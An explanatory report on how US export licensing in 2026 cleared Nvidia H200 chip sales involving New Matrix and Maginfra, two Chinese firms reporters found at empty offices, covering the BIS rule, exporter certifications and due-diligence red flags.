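# How US Export Licensing Cleared Nvidia Chip Sales Involving Two Chinese Companies With Empty Offices

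## Why these sales needed a US license

In 2026 the US Commerce Department cleared two young Chinese companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, to handle the H200, an Nvidia AI chip that requires US government permission to ship to China. On November 7 The New York Times reported that it had found nobody at the companies' listed addresses and that analysts linked both to blacklisted firms. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of the Times article, that New Matrix had nonetheless passed a national security review. Twelve days after the article appeared, a House committee released the government's licensing records for such chips.

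### The chip and the reason for the controls

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, and every later use of the model requires additional ones. An AI chip does thousands of them at once and has fast memory beside the processor so that calculations don't have to wait for data. A large model always needs more than one chip, so companies build several, commonly eight, into a server and link hundreds or thousands of servers in a data center. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are faster at this work than the H200, but the US has not allowed their sale to China.

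The H200 is very good by Chinese standards, though. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* in December 2025 that it was more than six times as powerful as the best US AI chip then available in China, and better than anything the Chinese chip designer Huawei planned to make for at least two years. He explained that Washington restricts even previous-generation chips because a buyer with enough of them can link them into a data center capable of training the most advanced models.

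The Biden administration imposed the restrictions because it feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and shrink the US lead in AI, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China's *Walling off China* (2025) that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that the US should not give up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has said that China's military does not rely on the company's chips. Against that, The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) described six years of procurement records suggesting that the People's Liberation Army had openly tried to get them. (Trying to buy a chip is not the same as depending on it, so the records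 answer Huang only in part. They do show that the demand exists.)

### Licenses and lists

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to named parties for a stated use, usually with conditions. Congress set out the present system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it. BIS decides which items need a license for which destinations, reviews exporters' applications with other agencies, issues the licenses and enforces the controls.

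Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers expect to refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. This policy applied to the H200 for China until January 2026. In a "case-by-case review", reviewers have no default answer and weigh each application on its facts.

Two government lists come up repeatedly in this story. News reports tend to call a company on either one "blacklisted", but the lists have very different legal effects.

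The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a license. Every H200 bound for China needs a license regardless of the buyer, so the list matters here mainly during the license review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters who want case-by-case treatment to certify, among other things, that the sale does not breach the government's restrictions on particular end users and end uses, which include the Entity List.

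The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of a defense act. Being listed does not by itself bar a company from receiving exports. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies are on the 2026 list, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

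### From Nvidia to a Chinese data center

Suppose a Chinese internet company wants a thousand H200s. Nvidia sells the chips, perhaps through a distributor, and ships them to a server assembler, which builds them into servers and delivers those to the internet company's data center. The internet company is the end user, but Commerce also has reason to vet the assembler because it holds the chips temporarily. New Matrix got its clearance for this kind of assembly work.

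Diversion happens when an exported item goes to a user, use or place that the license does not allow. In the example, the assembler might deliver eight hundred chips as agreed and sell the other two hundred to a weapons laboratory, or the internet company might accept all the chips and then resell some. Restricted chips also reach China without any license. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies with no credentials in the field.

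A shell company has little or no staff, premises or business. A front company hides who it really acts for. People use the terms interchangeably, but the difference matters in this case. A shell may hold assets lawfully and have owners anybody can look up, while a front may have a busy factory. If the assembler in the example turns out to have a registration certificate but no workshop, it looks like a shell. An empty office isn't enough to call it a front, which requires evidence of who controls it, or to allege diversion, which requires evidence of where the chips went.

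### How the policy changed

The rules for selling AI chips to China have moved back and forth several times since the first controls.

- October 2022: The Commerce Department imposed the first controls on AI chips for China. By August 2024 C4ADS and The New York Times had identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities buying restricted Nvidia chips regardless.
- 2023: The Biden administration tightened the controls to catch newer chips that Nvidia was selling to China. Nvidia then produced another chip that fell within the limits, the H20, as Newsday recounts.
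- April to August 2025: The Trump administration halted H20 sales and reversed itself three months later, a sequence that Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, sets out. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government.
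- January 2026: BIS issued the rule that put this into effect, dated January 13 and in force from January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, if the applicant meets set requirements.
- May 14, 2026: Reuters reported that the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and that none had received a single chip. Beijing had told Chinese technology firms to pause their orders, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.
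- August 21, 2026: H200s had begun to reach China in limited numbers, reported James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- November 7, 2026: The New York Times published its report on New Matrix and Maginfra.
- November 17, 2026: Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was ending H200 sales to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).
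- November 19, 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced.

BIS approved the 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, but hardly any had shipped by the end of that period. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the committee there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

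### The bargain of December 2025

President Trump said the decision would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) explains that US law does not let the government charge a fee on exports, so the chips have to pass through US territory on their way to China for the government to collect the taxpayers' 25 percent share. Kessler gave a more strategic reason in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

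The H200 decision also had a security rationale, though the account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Trump concluded that the risk was lower than it looked because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it every kind to overwhelm Huawei in its home market, and the H200 decision fell between the two.

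Nvidia made a similar argument. Jensen Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the American industry. When the January rule came out, the company praised it for letting Nvidia sell to "approved commercial customers, vetted by the Department of Commerce", according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

Members of both parties objected to the sales. A group of Democratic senators said the chips could aid China's military, make its cyberattacks more effective and strengthen its manufacturing. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the sales risked undercutting the strategic advantage Trump had won in his first term (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). McGuire estimated that if Nvidia exported three million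 H200s in a year, China would add at least three times as much AI computing power that year as it could on its own.

The dispute depends heavily on what Huawei can make, and the two sides are partly addressing different questions. The administration's reported claim is about systems, and a company can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. McGuire's claim is about single chips and, more importantly, how many of them Huawei can produce, which McGuire says is a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Both could be right about performance. But if Huawei can build only a small number of comparable systems, large H200 sales would still add a great deal to China's computing power, and McGuire's argument seems stronger on that point.

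So far, neither the hopes nor the fears have fully come true. BIS approved far fewer chips than the three million in McGuire's example, and China refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, suggests in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing refused them because it would rather build up demand for its own chipmakers. The refusals count against the theory that sales would keep China attached to American hardware. They also kept deliveries well below what the critics had feared, though American vetting had little to do with that.

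Both arguments depend on knowing who the buyer is, but the security argument depends on it more. The administration promised to allow H200 sales only to approved customers in China under controlled conditions, and Nvidia's statement relied on the same vetting. If the vetting doesn't work, the security argument fails, while the economic argument still holds because the 25 percent comes in whoever is paying.

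Among the critics, McGuire's point about volume would hold even if every buyer were who it claimed to be. The fear of military use depends on who ends up with the chips, so nobody can test it against a particular license without finding out who is behind the companies named there. Checking those names against the Entity List is easier, but it finds only names that are on the list. New Matrix was 17 months old when the Times wrote about it, and a company that new can pass a search for its own name no matter who set it up.

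## What reporters found at New Matrix and Maginfra

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Maginfra's listed office appeared to be unused. In a second Times article, on November 7, Swanson and colleagues described a similar scene at New Matrix, examined its ownership in more detail, and named other approved companies with links to Chinese military suppliers. Both articles came out before the House committee released the licensing records, so readers could not yet check whether the approved licenses named either firm.

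### Cleared to assemble servers

Swanson and colleagues reported in the Times that the Trump administration gave New Matrix permission earlier in 2026 to build Nvidia's chips into computers for AI. Much of the coverage instead describes both companies as buyers, including Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary that refers to permission to purchase H200s.

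Commerce cleared New Matrix as a server assembler, and very probably Maginfra too, though the evidence on Maginfra is thinner. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a machine-written digest of the reporting, describes Maginfra's license as one to assemble servers for another customer.

The two roles are easy to confuse because server makers commonly buy chips and sell the finished machines. New Matrix could pay Nvidia for H200s and still be an assembler if someone else would end up using them.

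The government mainly needs to know what a buyer such as the internet company Baidu will do with its chips. When the buyer is an assembler, the government also needs to check the assembler's customer. AiSeek points out that the reports on New Matrix do not identify its customer. If New Matrix was building servers for a well-known company with its own clearance, the main risk would be that chips went missing before reaching that company. The risk would be much greater if the customer was as obscure as New Matrix.

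The assembly role also makes the missing premises harder to explain. A company that buys chips can put the servers in a rented data center and may need little more than an office of its own. An assembler needs a workshop with test equipment, plenty of electrical power and people to install the boards. Neither investigation is reported to have found one. (An assembler could pay a contract manufacturer to do the work, but then the chips would pass through the hands of yet another company, and the government would have reason to check that one too.)

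### What the reporters saw

New Matrix's listed address is in a new industrial park on the northwest edge of Beijing. Swanson and colleagues described a hollow gray shell with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been. The company was not in the building's directory. Staff at the park's property management office said they had no record of it, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the November article.

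At Maginfra, a Times reporter found a locked room with furniture in it but no visible sign of a company, according to AiSeek's digest. Tom's Hardware adds that receptionists at the New Matrix and Maginfra buildings were unfamiliar with the companies.

These are the best-supported facts in the case because reporters visited both addresses. The evidence of an empty office is stronger for New Matrix, since nobody could have been working in the unit at its address in the state the reporters found it. Bare wires in a new building suggest that nobody had ever fitted out the unit, although a departing tenant could also have taken the lights. The room at Maginfra's address was at least furnished, and the locked door could mean that the staff were out that day.

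The directory and the property managers' records are stronger evidence than the empty room because they don't depend on which day the reporter came. But they concern only one address, and a company may register in one place and work in another, which limits what an empty office can prove.

The reporters also found little about New Matrix online. On November 6, the day before the article appeared, its website listed no employees, vacancies or corporate history, according to AiSeek. HardverFokusz.hu describes both companies' websites as incomplete. The websites alone would be weak evidence, since many small suppliers have poor ones, but the reporters also found no working business at either address.

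### What company records show about New Matrix

New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it was created around June 2025, six months before Trump announced the H200 decision. Whoever set it up was therefore not responding to that decision, though they may have hoped for something like it or had other business in mind. The company also had little or no track record when Commerce reviewed it. If the approval came in the first half of 2026, New Matrix was about a year old at most.

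Chinese corporate records that the Times cited also connect two of the company's main owners to other companies. Those companies have links to the Chinese investment firm Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin, according to Times of AI. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024, saying the firm had helped the Chinese government acquire companies with strategically sensitive chip technology, according to AiSeek.

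Li is a second link to a company on the US Entity List. AiSeek identifies Li as chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed Chinese chip group. In 2021 the US added one of the group's subsidiaries, New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, to the list over work with the Chinese military.

Some summaries overstate how close these connections are. HardverFokusz.hu calls Li the founder of New Matrix, but Times of AI and AiSeek identify Li as the founder of Wise Road. The mistake would put the head of a blacklisted fund directly in charge of an approved chip handler. The reported chain is longer, running from New Matrix to two of its owners, then to certain other companies, and then to Wise Road and Li.

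Each step in that chain could be strong or weak. A Chinese company's registration typically names its shareholders, directors and legal representative, so a person named there might own most of the company or hold a minor post in it. The published summaries don't say which applies here, and they don't report that Wise Road itself owns any of New Matrix. Under the US rules, whether such links trigger a legal restriction depends largely on the size of the ownership stakes.

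The reported records don't show New Matrix dealing with the Chinese military, although Tom's Hardware refers to links with sanctioned Chinese military suppliers. The government reportedly objected that Wise Road acquired chip technology for the Chinese state. The military connection is even more distant, running through Li and Tsinghua Unigroup to New H3C Semiconductor.

### Maginfra and Inspur

HardverFokusz.hu reports that Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Times of AI attributes the connection to analysts, so it is best treated as an inference from the shared patents and staff. There is no reported finding that Inspur owns Maginfra.

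Shared staff would not be very surprising, since a young company that wanted to build AI servers in China might well hire people from Inspur. Shared patents are harder to explain by ordinary hiring if the two companies own them jointly or if one transferred them to the other. They would be weaker evidence of a connection if the same engineers were only listed as inventors on both companies' patents. It is unclear from the summaries which kind of sharing the Times found.

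Maginfra's overlap with Inspur makes it look more like a real business than New Matrix does, but also more worrying in one respect. Its people and patents from a server maker give some reason to think it could assemble servers. Inspur would need the same people and patents if it wanted to keep building Nvidia servers under another name. New Matrix's reported connections are to investors, and they don't indicate that anyone there knows how to build a server.

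### Whether New Matrix is a front

Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. According to AiSeek, they had examined company records and other Chinese-language material. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) notes that this remains speculation by analysts and that the US government has not confirmed it.

Their suspicion has a reasonable basis. The US blacklisted Wise Road in 2024. The next year, a new company appeared whose owners had connections to Wise Road's circle, and the year after that it got permission to handle chips that Washington would be unlikely to let Wise Road have. The company had no visible staff or premises. A fund trying to get around its blacklisting might do much the same.

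But investors often hold stakes in many companies, and two investors with past ties to Wise Road could be backing a server business of their own. The empty office doesn't rule this out, because a start-up with nothing to assemble had little reason to fit out a workshop or hire technicians while Beijing was holding up H200 imports.

That explanation fits an idle company better than one the property managers had never heard of. It also doesn't explain what New Matrix showed the US government to get clearance. Somebody had presumably described a business that could assemble the servers.

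On this evidence, New Matrix looks like a shell, at least at its listed address. The published evidence doesn't yet support calling it a front for Wise Road. Evidence of who funds New Matrix, who gives it instructions and who is due to receive its servers would settle the question.

### How many chips

Nobody has published the number of chips for New Matrix, and the coverage has no figure for Maginfra. The quotas in news reports are for other companies. In May, The Next Web reported that each license allowed companies the US had cleared to buy up to 75,000 chips.

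An assembler may not have its own quota in the same sense. If New Matrix built servers for an approved buyer, the chips would presumably count toward that buyer's total, and adding a separate figure for New Matrix would count them twice. So the 75,000 figure isn't a sound estimate of how many chips either company could handle.

It is also unknown whether New Matrix or Maginfra ever received a chip, and no report has traced a delivery to either company. AiSeek reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending in July, which left few chips for anyone to assemble. Sales rose sharply in the following quarter, so deliveries to an assembler were more plausible by the time the Times published.

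### The other approved companies

People familiar with the approvals told the Times that the US had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, including Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation. Times of AI reported that each of these three had approval for tens of thousands of chips and had not yet reached its limit.

The number had grown over the year. The US had cleared about ten buyers by May, and *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that ZTE had joined them. The growth may be smaller than it looks, though, because the November estimate also covers companies that only handle chips, such as New Matrix.

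Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, two less familiar names on the list, both have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers, according to Times of AI's account of the Times article. The summaries do not identify the suppliers, give the size of the stakes, or make clear whether the US cleared the two companies to buy chips or to assemble servers. They also do not mention empty offices at either company.

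Yindun and Jiatang present a different problem from New Matrix, where outsiders can't tell what the company is. They may be ordinary businesses with staff and premises, and a visitor to their offices might notice nothing wrong. Any concern about them depends on who owns them, which a reviewer would have to find in the records.

The two empty addresses are weak evidence of how common such cases are, because nobody has reported how many of the roughly two dozen companies the Times visited. Reporters had more reason to check unfamiliar companies than well-known ones like Baidu and BYD. The rest of the list could include more companies like New Matrix, or none.

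### How the government and the companies responded

New Matrix did not respond to the Times. No response from Maginfra appears in the later coverage.

A BIS spokesman told the Times that the agency carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. The spokesman also said BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These enforcement figures don't show what BIS reviewers knew about New Matrix. The reviewers may have missed its owners' connections to Wise Road, or found them and decided the risk was acceptable. Tom's Hardware raised the concern that Commerce was rubber-stamping applications, which would fit much better with reviewers having missed the connections.

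Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and that China was strictly limiting H200 imports in favor of domestic chips. There is good evidence for the import limits. Times of AI notes that Reuters had reported that same week that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. But Beijing can change those limits at its discretion, and they don't establish who New Matrix is. As reported, neither Rizzo nor the BIS spokesman disputed what the Times had found at the two addresses.

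Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times that neither Commerce nor Nvidia was doing enough to ensure companies followed the terms of their licenses. According to HardverFokusz.hu, she also worried that chips meant for server assembly could end up in prohibited networks. Nobody has reported that this happened at New Matrix or Maginfra. But assemblers are supposed to pass chips on to someone else, so chips leaving the workshop would not by itself look suspicious.

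## What the exporter must file and check

BIS first learns of a company like New Matrix from an exporter that wants to do business with it. The exporter, which may be Nvidia or a reseller of its chips, files the license application and supplies almost all the information in it: who is buying the chips, who will handle them on the way, who will use them and what precautions they will take. The exporter knows some of this firsthand and gets the rest from the buyer.

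### The parties to the sale

US export regulations divide the foreign parties to a sale into four roles, and the exporter has to name whoever fills them.

- The purchaser is the party abroad that has agreed to buy the item.
- An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that helps get the item to its destination.
- The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the item. A forwarder can't fill this role.
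- The end user is the party that finally uses it.

One company can have several roles. If BYD ordered H200s from Nvidia for its own data center, it would be the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user, and the application might name nobody else except a freight company.

A server assembler's role on a license depends on who buys the chips. If an internet company buys them and pays an assembler to put them into servers, the assembler is working as the company's agent and could reasonably appear as an intermediate consignee. If the assembler buys the chips and sells finished servers, it is the purchaser and probably the ultimate consignee as well, and the internet company is only the end user. None of the coverage gives New Matrix's role on its license.

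The assembler's role matters because the January 2026 rule requires the exporter to describe the physical security of the ultimate consignee, but not of an intermediate one. If the assembler is the ultimate consignee, BIS should get a description of the workshop where the chips will arrive. If it is an intermediate consignee, the description would cover its customer's data center, and BIS might learn very little about the workshop.

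BIS also needs the name of the assembler's customer, because without it nobody could tell a lawful delivery from diversion. The license covers delivery of a finished server to the end user named on it, but delivery to anyone else in China is a "transfer (in-country)" that needs its own license. The January rule left such transfers under the presumption of denial.

### Which chips qualify

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, a chip gets case-by-case review only if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

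TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

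The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This condition makes it harder for Nvidia to design a new chip to fit inside the limits, as it did in 2023. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. An H200 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China would still be subject to the presumption of denial.

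### What the exporter certifies

An application for a qualifying chip gets case-by-case review only if the exporter makes nine certifications. The table groups them by subject and shows where the information comes from.

| What the exporter must certify or supply | Source of the information | Outside check the rule requires before export |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance | Exporter | Test by an independent US laboratory |
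| Enough supply for US customers | Exporter, with supporting data | None |
| Sales to China within the cap | Exporter's sales figures | None |
| No military or weapons use, and no listed parties | Exporter | None |
| The recipient's customer screening | Ultimate consignee | None |
| Remote users, and limits on what they can do | Ultimate consignee or another party to the sale | None |
| The recipient's physical security | Exporter | None |

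The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It picks a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips perform as the application describes. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

So the rule requires independent evidence about the chip, whose specifications Nvidia already publishes, but none about the buyer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it deems appropriate. This gives BIS wide freedom to investigate but doesn't commit it to checking any particular buyer or statement.

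#### Supply and the cap

The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sales won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users.

The cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of what US customers have received for use in the United States. If US customers had received two million H200s, China and Macau could get one million, or a third of the combined total. The cap is therefore tighter than *BIS’s New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) suggests when it describes the effect as keeping at least half of the supply for the US market. But the US figure runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so sales that Nvidia made long before the policy changed raise the limit.

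Neither requirement has anything to do with who the buyer is. An exporter could meet both perfectly while selling to a front company.

#### Military use and listed parties

The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List or subject to certain financial sanctions, and that no such party will get remote access to the chips.

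This certification is the most relevant to the fears about New Matrix, but an exporter could make it honestly without knowing much about the company. Even a buyer majority-owned by a company on the Entity List would not currently face the list's restrictions for that reason alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to such subsidiaries in September 2025 and then suspended the change, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The military part of the certification does depend on what the buyer does, but the exporter mostly learns that from the buyer.

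#### Customer screening and remote access

In BIS's general guidance, "know your customer" means that the exporter should know its buyer, but in the January certification it means that the buyer should know the people who use its chips over the internet. Summaries of the January rule tend to confuse the two meanings.

A company can train a model on an H200 without owning one, by renting time on somebody else's. The exporter therefore has to list the intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient won't pass trained models to users not listed in the application unless BIS permits it.

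When BIS wrote these terms, renting out chips was otherwise mostly outside US export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this exemption to a 2009 BIS opinion. BIS narrowed the exemption on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Twelve million TPP is the output of about 760 H200s.

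The January rule's introduction is stricter about screening than its operative text. The introduction says that the ultimate consignee "will employ rigorous" procedures. The operative text only requires the exporter to get a description of the procedures and send it to BIS, and it sets no standard for what counts as rigorous.

The screening requirement is also a poor fit for an assembler. The regulation's text on screening is about remote access, but an assembler might hand the servers themselves to the wrong company. A Bureau of Industry and Security press release described the requirement more broadly, as the Chinese purchaser having "export compliance procedures, including customer screening", which would cover an assembler's own customers if the assembler was the purchaser.

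#### Physical security

The description of physical security is the certification most likely to have exposed an empty office. If New Matrix was the ultimate consignee, someone had to tell BIS how it would keep the chips safe, which would have been hard to describe for an empty office with no lights.

Several innocent explanations are possible. New Matrix may have had another site, or the exporter may have described premises that New Matrix planned to fit out. New Matrix may also have been an intermediate consignee, whose security the rule did not require the exporter to describe. The rule also lets an exporter qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before export. BIS could therefore have approved the license before receiving all the supporting information, but the exporter could not lawfully have shipped the chips until it filed that information.

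BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Its standing estimate of the time needed to complete the application form is 29.7 minutes. (That is a paperwork estimate, and it presumably leaves out any time spent investigating a customer. But it does give an idea of how little the form alone demands.)

### Red flags

BIS's general "know your customer" guidance applies to every exporter of controlled goods, including those that make the January certifications. It matters legally because many export violations depend on what the exporter knew, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter therefore can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts.

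Under the guidance, an exporter can normally accept what a customer says about itself. The duty to ask questions begins when there is a red flag, meaning something abnormal that suggests the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or place. BIS gives a list of examples:

- The customer has little or no business background.
- The product doesn't fit the customer's line of business. (BIS's own illustration is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.)
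- The customer is reluctant to say what the product is for.
- The customer doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway.
- The customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would usually finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- Delivery dates are vague, or the final destination is a freight forwarder.

An exporter that finds a red flag has to look into it, but the flag doesn't forbid the sale if there is a good explanation. If the concern remains, the exporter should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for example in a license application. Every H200 sale to China already involves an application, so an exporter with unresolved doubts about New Matrix should have described them in it.

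Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, reminded Nvidia of this guidance in a letter of June 2026. She wrote that an exporter that goes ahead despite an unexplained flag risks "having had 'knowledge'" that makes the sale a violation (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Deliberately ignoring a flag can also increase the penalty.

### What a desk search could have found

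New Matrix's clearest red flag is its age. Chinese registration records would have shown how new the company was, and its founding date can't have changed since. A young company isn't necessarily suspicious, particularly in AI, but New Matrix exactly fits the description "little or no business background."

A search would probably also have raised doubts about New Matrix's line of business, since no reporting shows that it had ever built a server. The bare website that reporters saw in November would have added to those doubts, although the site may have looked different when the exporter applied.

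A receptionist and a manager at the park's property management agency had no record of New Matrix, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which reprinted the Times article. A Mandarin speaker in California could have discovered this problem with the address by calling them, but only someone on site could have seen the wires hanging from the ceiling.

The owners' reported connections to Wise Road were also in corporate records, but finding them took more skill. An exporter that stopped at New Matrix's own entry would have missed them.

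Several of the other flags depend on things only the exporter could see, such as how New Matrix proposed to pay and whether it was vague about delivery. Its technical knowledge would have been especially revealing, because a company about to assemble H200 servers should be able to discuss its power supply and test equipment in detail, and Nvidia's engineers would recognize a bad answer. Declining installation help would mean less here, since installing the chips is the assembler's job. Nobody has reported on the dealings between New Matrix and its supplier.

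A basic desk search would therefore have raised at least one flag, and probably two. The published evidence doesn't show whether the exporter asked about them and got an answer it found convincing, or didn't ask. A convincing answer is plausible, since New Matrix might have named a well-known customer that vouched for it.

### Nvidia's reasons to look, and not to

Nvidia is in a better position than BIS to judge a chip buyer because it sees the orders, talks to the customer's engineers, and knows what a real server business needs. But it gets paid if the sale goes through, and every doubt it raises in an application makes the sale less likely.

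A false statement in an application, however, is itself a violation, and civil fines for breaking the export rules can reach twice the value of the transaction. In its annual report, Nvidia warns investors that violations could lead to fines, criminal sanctions and limits on its business, as Warren's letter notes. But such penalties deter a company only if it thinks somebody will find out. An exporter that asks few questions also leaves less evidence of what it knew, which is why the guidance treats willful blindness so severely.

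The government isn't a disinterested check on these incentives either, since it collects 25 percent on each H200 sold to China.

In a quotation published by Tom's Hardware, Liza Tobin criticized the due diligence of both Nvidia and the Commerce Department in making sure that companies follow their license terms. Her criticism therefore covers what happens after delivery as well as the original vetting. She did not identify, in that quotation, a particular check that either had skipped at New Matrix.

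Nvidia said in January that Commerce vets its H200 customers, NewsNation reported. That is accurate but incomplete. BIS decides who gets a license, but it relies on the exporter for much of what it knows about the buyer. If Nvidia treats BIS's approval as proof that a customer is sound, and BIS treats Nvidia's certifications as proof too, neither has really checked the customer.

Nvidia has said more about its checks on a different customer, Megaspeed, a data-center company in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia said that there was no evidence of smuggling, that it had "engaged with the U.S. government", and that its compliance team had looked into the company. Times reporters who followed Megaspeed's business listings found, among other things,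 a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia had therefore seen how much reporters could learn by visiting a customer's listed addresses more than a year before the New Matrix article.

The exporter's checks matter even more when a sale needs no license. The Trump administration decided not to enforce a Biden-era rule that would have let the government scrutinize more buyers. A former Commerce official complained that the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence", according to PC Gamer's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation into Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Her complaint doesn't apply directly to New Matrix, which BIS did review.

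Later in November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that two of Nvidia's customers in California were Chinese-owned. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported that one was an Nvidia "preferred partner" and the other had changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent. Either Nvidia didn't know who owned these companies, or it knew and considered the sales lawful. If it knew, the sales wouldn't show that its research was poor, but they would suggest that Nvidia checks only whether a sale is legal.

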